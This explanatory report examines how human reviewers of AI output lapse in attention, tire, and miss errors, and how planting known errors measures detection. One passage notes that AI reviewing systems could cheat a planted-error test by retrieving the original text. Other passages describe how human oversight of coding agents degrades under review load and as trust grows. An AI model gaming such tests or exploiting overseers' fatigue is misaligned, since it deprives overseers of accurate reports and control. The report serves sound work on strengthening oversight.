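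Even that is probably too favourable. Two of the four datasets behind the figure come from a study of children in which experts identified mind wandering by looking at the children's eye movements, so eye movements were likely to distinguish mind wandering from attention in those datasets.

Reading time is an even less reliable sign of attention. If anything, people took slightly longer over a passage when their minds were wandering, so a reviewer who spends a long time on a page may be studying it or thinking about something else.

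In the studies that Mézière and colleagues review, machine-learning models that combine many eye-movement measures identified mind wandering with 59–74% accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often readers' minds wandered. If readers were attentive 70% of the time, a program that always answered "attentive" would be right 70% of the time. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) also caution, in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, that gaze is only a substitute for attention, which researchers have to infer. A gaze record could show that a reviewer never looked at a page, but it is much weaker evidence that they took in a page they did look at.

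### Interruptions

The people reading Sherlock Holmes at home also recorded every interruption, such as a message or a family member coming in. They averaged 7.2 interruptions, about half of which they started themselves. Interruptions and the lapses they noticed together disrupted their reading about once every four minutes.

Most of the interruptions were short. Neither their number nor the number of self-caught lapses predicted how well people answered 50 questions about the stories. Chevet and colleagues suggest that readers went back over the text to pick up the story again. People who had more interruptions that did not involve a phone, computer or other medium answered slightly better. Rereading could explain that too, but with so many comparisons it could easily be chance.

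Interruptions seem to do more damage when people are following a procedure. In an experiment in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* (2019), participants who had to carry out steps in a fixed order continued with the wrong step in 22.3% of cases after long interruptions and 6.8% after short ones.

*Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) describes a common explanation that a person's intention to continue the original task and their memory of which steps they have completed both fade during an interruption. The longer the interruption, the harder it is to resume in the right place.

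Checking a claim against its source is also a procedure, in which the reviewer finds the source, locates the right passage, compares it with the claim and records a verdict. If the phone rings just after the reviewer opens the source, they might remember ten minutes later that they opened it, assume they finished the comparison, and go on to the next claim. In a log of opened documents, the claim would appear to have been checked. Marking the unfinished claim before answering the phone would presumably prevent most such mistakes, although these experiments did not involve reviewing documents.

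The number of interruptions alone does not predict how many errors people will make. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (2026), different groups faced between 24 and 214 interruptions during a series of multistep tasks. Every group made more sequence errors in interrupted tasks than in uninterrupted ones, but groups interrupted more often made fewer errors in the interrupted tasks. Perhaps people who expect an interruption take more care to remember their place.

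In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples* (2023), two groups took short cognitive tests during their ordinary days and reported being interrupted during about a quarter of the tests. They did worse on working memory and sustained attention in those tests. The interruptions may have caused this, but people are also more likely to be interrupted at hectic moments, when they might have done worse anyway.

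### Attention over a long session

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a clock face in small, regular steps and pressing a key whenever it made a double step. They missed a larger share of the double steps after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other monotonous monitoring tasks.

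Mackworth's pointer kept moving when people stopped paying attention, but a reviewer sets their own pace and can reread a paragraph, so their attention may decline less over time. There is some evidence that attention still declines during reading. *Mind wandering during attention performance* describes a reading task of about half an hour in which most participants' minds wandered more in the second half. The exception was a group with many symptoms of inattention, whose minds wandered more from the start and stayed at that level.

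Schad's readers showed no decline in sensitivity to errors (d′) during the first half of the session. In the second half, their sensitivity fell by an estimated 0.014 per page. Over roughly 100 pages, that would be a fall of about 1.4, which is very large relative to the average of 2.15. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The people reading at home showed the opposite pattern, catching themselves drifting 9.5 times in the first half of the text and 5.1 times in the second. Chevet and colleagues suggest that the readers became more involved as the story went on. They may also have become worse at noticing their lapses, or tired of pressing the key. Interruptions, which are harder to overlook, also fell by about half, which gives some support to the first explanation. An AI-written market report is unlikely to become more engaging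 towards the end, so its reviewer's lapses probably follow a pattern closer to that of Schad's students.

In the invented example, the reviewer reads the whole report before comparing any claims with sources. If attention declines along the way, it will be lowest during those comparisons, which are the checks most likely to catch an error. Comparing the most important claims early would reduce this problem.

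### From student readers to paid reviewers

None of these experiments measured lapses in people reviewing AI output, so applying their results to a paid expert involves some guesswork. An expert has a professional reason to care about the report, and may find its subject more interesting than students find a passage about penguins. Checking is also more active than reading. A reviewer whose mind wanders while searching a filing for a number will not find it, and will probably notice that they have stopped working.

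This protection is weaker once the right page is open. After 40 claims that matched their sources, a reviewer may glance at the forty-first and mark it correct without really comparing it with its source. A long run of correct claims makes checking more like watching Mackworth's pointer, which rarely requires a response. AI reports can also be much harder to understand than the children's stories in the gibberish experiments.

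A reasonable starting estimate is that attention lapses 20–40% of the time during plain reading. The earlier assumption that the reviewer is attentive 80% of the time is at the favourable end of that range. The assumption of 90% when comparing claims with sources is plausible, but these experiments provide no measurement to support it.

An organisation could get its own estimate by occasionally interrupting reviewers with a thought probe. If they reported drifting at 15 of 50 probes, the estimate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The answers would have to be anonymous, because reviewers who thought their manager would see them would have a reason to claim they were paying attention.

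## Calculating what lapses do to coverage

Thought probes estimate how often a reviewer's mind wanders, but not whether the lapses are short and scattered or long enough to cover whole pages. The length of lapses matters when errors are close together or when a manager is deciding whether to add a second reader. A simple model of attention can show how much it matters.

### A model with two states

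Suppose that at each claim the reviewer is either attentive or in a lapse. An attentive reviewer has a probability α of being in a lapse at the next claim, and a reviewer in a lapse has a probability β of being attentive at the next. These probabilities don't depend on anything before the current claim, so the model is a Markov chain.

The two probabilities probably depend on different things. *Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024) notes that people often drift away from a task without noticing, but that coming back involves recognising that their mind has wandered. If so, dull material might mainly raise α, and a habit of checking one's own attention would raise β.

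Over a long review, lapses end about as often as they begin. If *a* is the share of claims at which the reviewer is attentive, lapses begin at a rate of *a*α per claim and end at a rate of (1 − *a*)β. Setting the two equal gives

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A lapse lasts exactly *k* claims with probability (1 − β)^(k−1) × β, and the average of these lengths is 1/β.

If α = 0.03 and β = 0.07 for the invented report, the reviewer is attentive at 70% of claims. That is less than the 80% assumed earlier but in the middle of the range that Mézière and colleagues cite for reading. The average lapse lasts about 14 claims, which at 40 words per claim and 240 words a minute is almost two and a half minutes and more than a page. The reviewer would have about six lapses in the whole report. Half of all lapses end within ten claims, but about one in nine lasts more than 30.

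These values apply to the first reading. Comparing 14 claims with their sources at two minutes each takes 28 minutes, and few people lose attention for that long while checking a filing.

### What the average hides

Attentive coverage is the share of claims that the reviewer reads while attentive. It averages 70% here, but it varies from one review to the next, with a standard deviation of approximately

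$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} \times \frac{1+r}{1-r}}, \qquad r = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

where *n* is the number of claims. The quantity *r* measures how strongly attention at one claim predicts attention at the next. In the example it is 0.9, because the reviewer has a 97% chance of being attentive after an attentive claim and a 7% chance after a missed one. For 300 claims the formula gives 11.5 percentage points, and an exact calculation gives 11.3. Roughly one review in six would have attentive coverage below 59%.

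Much shorter lapses can produce the same average. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.70, the reviewer is still attentive at 70% of claims, but *r* is zero, so their attention at each claim is independent of their attention at the one before.

| | Independent lapses (α = 0.30, β = 0.70) | Long lapses (α = 0.03, β = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Average attentive coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average length of a lapse | 1.4 claims | 14.3 claims |
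| Standard deviation over 300 claims | 2.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Chance of missing all of a given 20-claim passage | Under one in a billion | 7.6% |
| Chance of missing all of five adjacent errors | 0.2% | 22% |

If the report consists of 15 passages of 20 claims each, a reviewer with long lapses misses every claim in about one passage, which might be the section on pending lawsuits.

The length of lapses doesn't change the average number of errors caught, so a company that reviews thousands of similar reports and cares only about the total could ignore it. But length matters to someone who has to rely on one report, especially if the AI tends to make several mistakes in the same table.

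Reviewers can recover some of the lost coverage by rereading. If they attentively reread the last five claims whenever they notice a lapse, attentive coverage rises from 70% to about 79%, which takes five more minutes over the whole report. Rereading the last 15 claims raises it to about 90% and takes 16 more minutes. On the earlier assumptions about detection, a reviewer who used those 16 minutes to reread would find about 0.6 more errors on average, compared with about 0.2 if they used them to compare eight more claims with sources. This assumes that the reviewer notices every lapse as it ends, which is optimistic.

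### Adding a second reader

If a second person also reads the report, is attentive 70% of the time, and lapses independently of the first, both miss a given claim with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the number of missed claims falls from 90 to 27. A whole passage is also much less likely to go unread, since both readers would miss the same 20-claim passage in about one report in twelve.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does the same calculation for inspectors who each find 70% of faults. Two would find 91% and three would find 97.3% if they were independent of each other, but Cymek warns that people who duplicate each other's work rarely are.

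One reason two readers miss the same claims is that the same passages are tedious for everyone. Suppose 100 of the report's 300 claims are in notes on method, where each reader lapses 70% of the time, and each lapses only 10% of the time elsewhere. Each reader still misses 30% of the claims overall, but both miss 49 claims in the notes and two elsewhere, or 17% of the total, even if they never confer. When each reader misses 30% of the claims, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their lapses. As ρ approaches one, this share approaches 30%, and the second reader catches almost nothing that the first missed.

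Readers may also put in less effort because they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek cites a laboratory study in which the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors when the first was a highly reliable colleague. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. If knowing about a careful first reader cut the second reader's attention to 50%, 15% of claims would get past both readers, even if their lapses were otherwise independent.

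Cymek's own two experiments are more encouraging. In each, about 20 people searched images for rare targets alone, and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Neither inspector in a pair showed signs of loafing when the second could not see the first one's marks, but the second searched for less time when the marks were visible. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The images simulated mammograms, so the size of the gain may not carry over to text, but hiding the first inspector's marks takes little effort.

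### Fatigue curves

The model so far keeps α and β constant for three hours, but in *Mind wandering during attention performance*, most readers' minds wandered more as they read on. In a reaction-time task in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, mind wandering rose from the first of four blocks to the second and then levelled off. If α doubled to 0.06 after the first quarter of the hypothetical review and stayed there, attentive coverage would average 58% instead of 70%.

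Researchers who study when an AI should hand a decision to a person, a field known as learning to defer, have usually assumed that the person's accuracy is constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption in a system called FALCON. Their simulated expert improves briefly while warming up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

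$$w(x) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(x-m)}}$$

Here *w* is the chance of a correct answer after *x* cases, *k* is the steepness of the decline and *m* is its midpoint. Only cases the expert handles cause fatigue, and the expert does not recover during a session. In a session of 100 cases, with one of the example settings (a peak of 95%, a floor of 50%, *k* = 0.09 and the midpoint halfway through), the expert is right 92% of the time at the 20th case, 73% at the 50th and 53% at the 80th. If an AI working alone is right 65% of the time, the expert becomes less accurate than the AI after about 58 cases. Sending the expert an average case after that makes the combined result worse.

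FALCON learns when to stop sending cases to a tiring expert. In the "rapid fatigue" scenario, where the simulated expert's accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, FALCON averaged about 72% accuracy across different divisions of the work between AI and expert, compared with 67% for the best method that ignores fatigue. When the simulated expert hardly tired, the advantage was less than one percentage point, so FALCON's benefit depends on how much real experts tire.

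*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to AI coding agents. A guard program either allows each action or sends it to a simulated reviewer, who catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. The reviewer's reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan ran this on 125 actions, many deliberately difficult.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
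|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each harmless action sent for review leaves the reviewer with less attention for a dangerous one later. But the result follows directly from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted the curve to data from human reviewers. For a reviewer who tired more slowly or recovered after a break, the safest setting could be much closer to reviewing everything.

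Zhang and colleagues do use one curve from real experts, from a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the share of cancers found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a far larger study covering 360 experts and mammograms from more than a million women, found no such fall. The experts were no less likely to detect cancer after examining 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. By the 200th woman, they recalled 3.24% for further tests, down from 4.66% at the start, and spent 55 seconds on each woman, down from 74.

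The researchers think the experts became less willing to recall someone, not better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In a review of AI output, the same change would lead reviewers to raise fewer flags late in the session, and most of the missing flags would have been false alarms.

This is strong evidence against assuming a steep decline for every skilled reviewer. The experts were doing real work with serious consequences, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, and they chose their own pace and breaks, as most reviewers of AI reports do. But they were making a highly practised judgement about one kind of image, so someone checking an unfamiliar 12,000-word report may tire sooner.

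If reviewers do tire, two readers who both start on page one will be most tired on the same pages. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the trial that supplied these data, proposed giving the two experts their cases in different orders for this reason. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the change had no effect in short sessions. The two-reader calculation suggests the benefit would be small. If both readers' attention fell steadily from 90% to 50%, both would miss the same 10.3% of claims when reading in the same order and the same 7.7% when reading in opposite orders. Opposite orders also would not help with passages that are tedious regardless of when they are read.

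### Watching less as trust grows

A reviewer may also stop checking because the AI has been right so far. This is at least partly a decision, and even a fully alert reviewer can make it.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) includes a simulated overseer that behaves this way. The overseer has a trust score *t*, which starts at 0.5, and watches each of the AI's attempts at a task with probability 1 − *t*. Watching an attempt with no failure raises *t* by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.95, and catching a failure resets it to zero. The chance of watching therefore starts at 50%, can fall to 5%, and jumps to 100% after a caught failure.

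Under these rules, about 23 faultless attempts in a row are enough, on average, to lower the chance of watching to 5%. If 5% of attempts fail, the overseer watches about 8% of attempts in the long run and so catches about 8% of failures. If 20% fail, it watches about 26%. The worker in Lijo's model knows the AI's error rate, but this overseer knows only what it sees, so watching less makes it less likely to see a reason to watch more.

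Zavattari and colleagues chose these numbers rather than measuring them on people. They built the overseer to estimate how much supervision a modified AI model would save. Human annotators confirmed its judgements about which attempts needed intervention, but nobody tested whether real supervisors follow this rule when watching.

Surveys and interviews support the claim that people pay less attention as they come to trust an AI, but don't show how much less. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they pay less attention after an agent has performed reliably several times. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task, as well as to their confidence in the AI. If oversight depended only on trust, people would check a bank transfer as often as a spelling correction,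 which most presumably do not do.

### Fitting the model to real reviewers

Bastian and Sackur (2013), in *Mind wandering at the fingertips*, fitted the two-state model to data from 47 people doing a simpler task. Participants watched a digit appear every two seconds and pressed a key for each one except 3. Response times vary more when people's minds wander, so the researchers used them to infer when each participant was probably on task. In each two-second step, the chance of switching averaged 0.11 from attentive to wandering and 0.18 from wandering to attentive. This implies attentive periods of about 18 seconds and lapses of about 11 seconds.

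At normal reading speed, a reader passes only about one claim during an 11-second lapse. With these rates, the share of the 300 claims read attentively would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, barely more than the 2.8 expected from independent lapses, and a reader would almost never miss a whole passage. The most alarming figures therefore depend on the invented example's assumption that lapses are long.

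Reading could well produce longer lapses than the digit task, which requires a response every two seconds. The model also matched people's own reports only weakly. On a scale from 1 (on task) to 2 (wandering), its typical score was 1.44 when participants said their minds were wandering and 1.38 when they said they were on task.

The model may also be wrong to assume that a lapse is equally likely to end at every claim, however long it has lasted. *Recognizing Mind Wandering* (2026), which models attention during meditation, lets the chance of leaving a state depend on the time already spent in it, which makes very short and very long episodes rarer. With its setting for the spread of episode lengths, the standard deviation in the invented example would drop from about 11 points to 7. There may also be more than two states. *Coexistence of thought types as an attentional state* investigates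 whether people can be partly on task and partly elsewhere, and Henríquez, Chica and colleagues (2016), in *Fluctuating Minds*, question whether mind wandering is a stable state.

An attentive share of 70%, estimated from thought probes, determines only the ratio of α to β, and planted errors spaced far apart have the same limitation. Pairs of planted errors five claims apart would be more useful because they could help tell long lapses from independent ones. If attentive reviewers catch 80% of such errors, someone who catches the first of a pair should catch the second about 70% of the time with long lapses, compared with 56% with independent lapses. An organisation would need roughly 160 pairs to have a good chance of detecting that difference, so it would have to pool many reviews.

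In *Estimating Latent Attentional States Based on Simultaneous Binary and Continuous Behavioral Measures*, Chen (2015) combines hits and misses with a continuous measure such as response time, and estimates how long each attentional state lasts. Chen tested the method on simulations and on rodents detecting visual signals. For human reviewers, time per claim would be a noisier signal than response times in the digit task, because some claims take longer to read.

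| Quantity to estimate | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive share | Thought probes at random moments | Honest answers |
| α and β separately | Close pairs of planted errors, or timings combined with hits and misses | Many reviews needed |
| Correlation between two readers' lapses | Both readers' results on the same planted errors | An error that is hard to see looks like a shared lapse |
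| Fatigue curve | Planted errors at random positions in long sessions | Reviewers who tire may stop early |
| Effect of trust on watching | Records of what reviewers opened after correct runs and after caught errors | Stakes and time pressure change too |

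## Measuring detection by planting known errors

Planting known errors in an output can measure how many errors a reviewer will miss, which estimates of attention only suggest. The hard part is making the planted errors similar enough to real ones that the result applies to both.

### Choosing and placing the errors

The best planted errors imitate mistakes the AI system has already made. If past corrections show that it quotes last year's figures or confuses two subsidiaries, the planted errors should include those mistakes. For a new system with no record of corrections, the planted errors can be violations of a written standard. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial of training for junior doctors, used manuscripts with ten deliberate errors each, created by breaking published guidelines for reporting medical research.

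Errors also differ in how much they matter. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers to test AI reviewing systems. At first they had a language model alter randomly chosen passages, but it sometimes changed a claim in the abstract and other times a minor implementation detail. They then had a model map how the statements in each paper support its main claims, and planted contradictions at varying distances from those claims, each in a separate copy of the paper. The AI reviewers found fewer of the contradictions that were further from the main claims. For a business report, it is probably enough to separate errors that would change the reader's decision from errors that would not.

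The position of the errors determines what the result measures. If someone scatters them at random across all 300 claims in the invented report, the share of errors the reviewer finds estimates the catch rate, and the share found among those in claims the reviewer examined estimates the detection rate. Placing errors at random within each section also ensures that the last pages and the dense tables contain some.

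Each planted error needs its own check. A reviewer with the sources must be able to establish that it is wrong, and it should not create an obvious contradiction unless the AI's own errors do. For example, changing a revenue figure but not the growth rate beside it gives the reviewer two chances to notice the error. A trial run also helps catch faults in the setup. During the experiment on AI reviewers described earlier, Lijo found that an invisible character in three company names was making source look-ups fail, and had to rerun 23 reviews.

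### Hiding, scoring and removing them

The reviewer should receive the altered copy without its version history or access to the clean draft. Teo and colleagues point out that a reviewing system could cheat on their test by finding the original paper online and comparing the two versions. A human reviewer with a document-comparison tool could do the same by accident.

Scoring requires rules, written in advance, for deciding whether a comment such as "the figures in this section look high" counts as finding a planted error in one of those figures. Lijo counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true value, which is strict but leaves little room for argument. Automatic scoring adds its own errors. The AI model that Teo and colleagues used as a judge almost never credited a review with a detection it had not made, but it recognised only 86.8% of the real detections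 in a test. With that judge, a reviewer who found 46% of the planted errors would appear to have found 40%.

False alarms need recording as well. Suppose the reviewer of the invented report flags 17 claims, of which eight are planted errors, six are real errors and three are correct. The list of planted errors identifies the first eight immediately, but somebody has to check the other nine against the sources to tell the real errors from the false alarms.

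After the review, the planted errors that the reviewer missed are still in the text. The safest way to remove them is to copy the reviewer's genuine corrections into the clean draft. Even then, a correction may depend on a planted error. If the reviewer adjusted a growth rate to agree with a planted revenue figure, restoring the original revenue figure leaves the growth rate wrong. The claims that the planted errors replaced also need checking, since the reviewer has never seen the originals. Airports have the same problem with false threats in baggage scans. At the airport described below, a screener who finds one must inspect the image again without it.

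Planted errors in code need an extra safeguard, because a reviewer's approval may automatically merge them into a working product. The errors should go only in a copy of the code that nobody can deploy.

### The uncertainty in a small test

If a reviewer finds eight of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 40%, but the reviewer's true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range for it. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, *n* as the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

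$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here that gives (0.496 ± 0.235)/1.192, or about 22% to 61%. Our earlier assumptions for the invented review, with 65 claims compared and the other 235 only read, imply a catch rate of about 31%. That falls within this range, so the result would neither confirm the assumptions nor rule them out.

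The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when the observed detection rate is near 0% or 100%. For a reviewer who finds all 20 planted errors, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A reviewer with a perfect score on a short test may therefore still miss some errors in real work. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of such errors, an organisation would need to plant about 59 and have the reviewer find them all.

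Planting more errors narrows the range, but slowly. Finding 40 of 100 gives an interval of 31% to 50%. All these calculations treat each planted error as an independent trial, so they understate the uncertainty if several errors fall within one long lapse in the reviewer's attention.

### Estimating the number of real errors

Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors the output contained. If the reviewer found 40% of the planted errors, and planted and real errors are equally hard to find, the real errors they found should be about 40% of the total:

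$$\text{real errors in all} \approx \frac{\text{real errors found}}{\text{share of planted errors found}} = \frac{6}{8/20} = 15$$

This estimate happens to match the invented report exactly, but a single test would rarely be so accurate. Replacing 40% with the two ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of 10 to 27 real errors. The reviewer may also have caught more or fewer of the real errors than expected by chance, and allowing for that too widens the range to roughly 7 to 34.

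Misclassified flags also affect the estimate. If nobody checked the three false alarms and they were counted as real errors, the estimate would rise from 15 to 22 or 23.

The formula requires only that planted and real errors have the same average chance of detection, so individual errors can vary in difficulty. When the averages differ, the estimate is wrong by the ratio between them. Suppose a reviewer finds 40% of the planted errors and six real ones. The formula then estimates that the report contained 15 real errors. If the reviewer's detection rate for real errors was only 20%, the report contained about 30, twice the estimate. If the rate was 60%, it contained about ten.

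The estimate can be wrong if the planted errors differ in type from the real ones. Suppose that ten of the 15 real errors are wrong figures and five are faulty inferences, but all 20 planted errors are wrong figures. A reviewer who finds 40% of wrong figures and no faulty inferences will find four real errors. Dividing four by 40% gives an estimate of ten real errors, which leaves out the five faulty inferences.

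Planting both types and making a separate estimate for each helps, but not when the reviewer finds no real errors of one type. If the chance of finding a faulty inference is 10%, a reviewer will miss all five about 59% of the time, and the estimate for that type will be zero. It is more honest to report that reviewers rarely find such errors and that their number is unknown. The same problem arises with position. Errors planted only in the opening pages will overstate detection if the reviewer tires, and so understate the number of real errors. (Estimates that compare two reviewers or audit a sample of claims rest on different assumptions, which a later section covers.)

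### Deliberate flaws in journal papers

Medical journals have tested peer reviewers by planting weaknesses in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a weekly journal had accepted, with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, the 221 who returned reports commented on a median of two weaknesses, and none commented on more than five.

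In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three papers during the study, and each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing.

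These are low rates for experts reviewing papers in their own field, but they probably understate what the reviewers noticed. An editor mainly wants to know whether to publish, so a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven, whereas the reviewer of an AI report is supposed to correct every error they find. The trial also shows why studies should report detection rates by type of error. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

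Most of the reviewers in the trial received either a workshop or a self-taught training package, and neither made much difference to how many errors they found. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of peer-reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

### False threats in baggage scans

Airports plant errors on a far larger scale. Software called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it.

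Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million false threats. They asked how many false threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average.

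Reliability changes with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r* is the original reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

By this formula, scores based on 20 false threats per screener would have a reliability of only about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation in scores would be luck. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations that a test with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching those levels would take about 170 and 390 false threats per screener, respectively. The numbers would differ for people reviewing AI reports, who may vary more or less than screeners do. But a manager who ranks reviewers by how many of 20 planted errors each found is probably ranking them mostly by chance.

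The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more false threats did better in these tests. This is good evidence that planted errors measure something real, although Buser and colleagues note that an earlier study found such a correlation in only one of two datasets. Screeners may still find real and false threats at different rates. If the planted errors are much too easy, a test can still rank people correctly, but its estimate of total errors will be wrong.

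Because the records cover whole shifts, they can also show when detection falls. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of such data. When the workload was high, the share of threats found fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on.

### Recording what the reviewer looked up

When a reviewer misses a planted error, the score alone doesn't show whether they failed to check the claim or checked it badly. Lijo's experiment distinguished these cases by logging the reviewer's look-ups. Each draft brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and contained either no planted error or one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period, one from another company, or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could see the filings only through a tool that displayed one line of one company's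 statement at a time, so the log recorded how much it had checked.

The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caught 0% of the wrong figures with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each rate comes from only 25 faulty drafts, so the middle two are imprecise. One random look-up would have exposed the error about 15% of the time, so the model chose fairly well where to look.

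In the part of the experiment where the model decided how much to check, it left 16 wrong figures uncorrected. In all 16 cases, it had not looked at any line that would have exposed the error, so comparing more carefully would not have helped. In all 20 cases where it did look at such a line, it corrected the figure. Lijo's caution about applying the results to people matters here, because a person can look at the right page and misread it.

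The same record for a human reviewer would show which claims they compared with a source. Suppose the reviewer compares the claims containing four of the 20 errors planted in the invented report, and only reads the claims containing the other 16. The table shows one possible result and what ten such reports with the same rates would add.

| How the reviewer treated the claim | Found in one report | 95% interval | Found in ten reports | 95% interval |
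|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared it with a source | 3 of 4 | 30–95% | 30 of 40 | 60–86% |
| Only read it | 5 of 16 | 14–56% | 50 of 160 | 25–39% |
| Either | 8 of 20 | 22–61% | 80 of 200 | 33–47% |

One report gives almost no information about how well the reviewer compares claims with sources, because the interval covers nearly every plausible detection rate. Ten reports are enough to show that comparing works better than reading, but too few to measure the difference precisely.

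### Errors that look planted

A fake bomb inserted into a baggage scan sometimes looks wrong because it lies at an odd angle to a neatly packed laptop or appears to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images with inserted threats that other screeners had already rated for realism. Odd angles made threats easier to find, while apparent collisions with other objects had no clear effect. Only about one image in six had a poorly aligned threat, so the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

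Text may be more vulnerable to this problem because planted errors can read oddly. Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their planted contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Suppose a third of the errors planted in the invented report read oddly, and the reviewer finds 70% of those but only 25% of the rest. The overall detection rate is still 40%, which implies that the six real errors the reviewer found came from a total of 15. But if real errors resemble the planted ones that read smoothly, the 25% rate applies and the total is 24.

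An error that reads naturally can also be easy to detect. In Lijo's briefs, a figure copied from another company appeared twice in the same draft, and the AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors when it had at least one look-up, compared with 44–67% of the other types. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with real ones but couldn't, because the model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

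A simple precaution is to mix some planted errors with real errors from earlier reports and ask colleagues, who know that every passage contains a mistake, which ones were planted. If they can tell, the planted errors need rewriting.

### Reviewers who expect a test

Planting errors makes them more common than they would be in ordinary work. With 20 added to correct claims, the invented report contains 35 errors in 300 claims, or 12% instead of 5%. People are less likely to notice rare targets than common ones, so a reviewer who keeps finding errors may become more alert than usual. The test would then overstate how many errors the reviewer finds in an ordinary report. This overstatement is likely to grow as AI systems improve and real errors become rarer. Planting two errors in each of ten such reports also provides 20 planted errors, but raises the error rate only to 5.7%.

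When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced technology that shows airport screeners false threats, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent and record their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). An organisation that plants errors in every reviewer's work all year gets both the extra alertness and a measurement under its normal conditions. Testing reviewers for one week a year only measures how they perform in that week.

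Knowing that they are being tested may affect reviewers less than one would expect. Godlee, Gale and Martyn did not tell one of their five groups of reviewers that it was in a study, and that group found about as many weaknesses as the others. But the trial had only about 44 reports per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. A paid reviewer who expects consequences also has more reason to change their behaviour than a volunteer peer reviewer.

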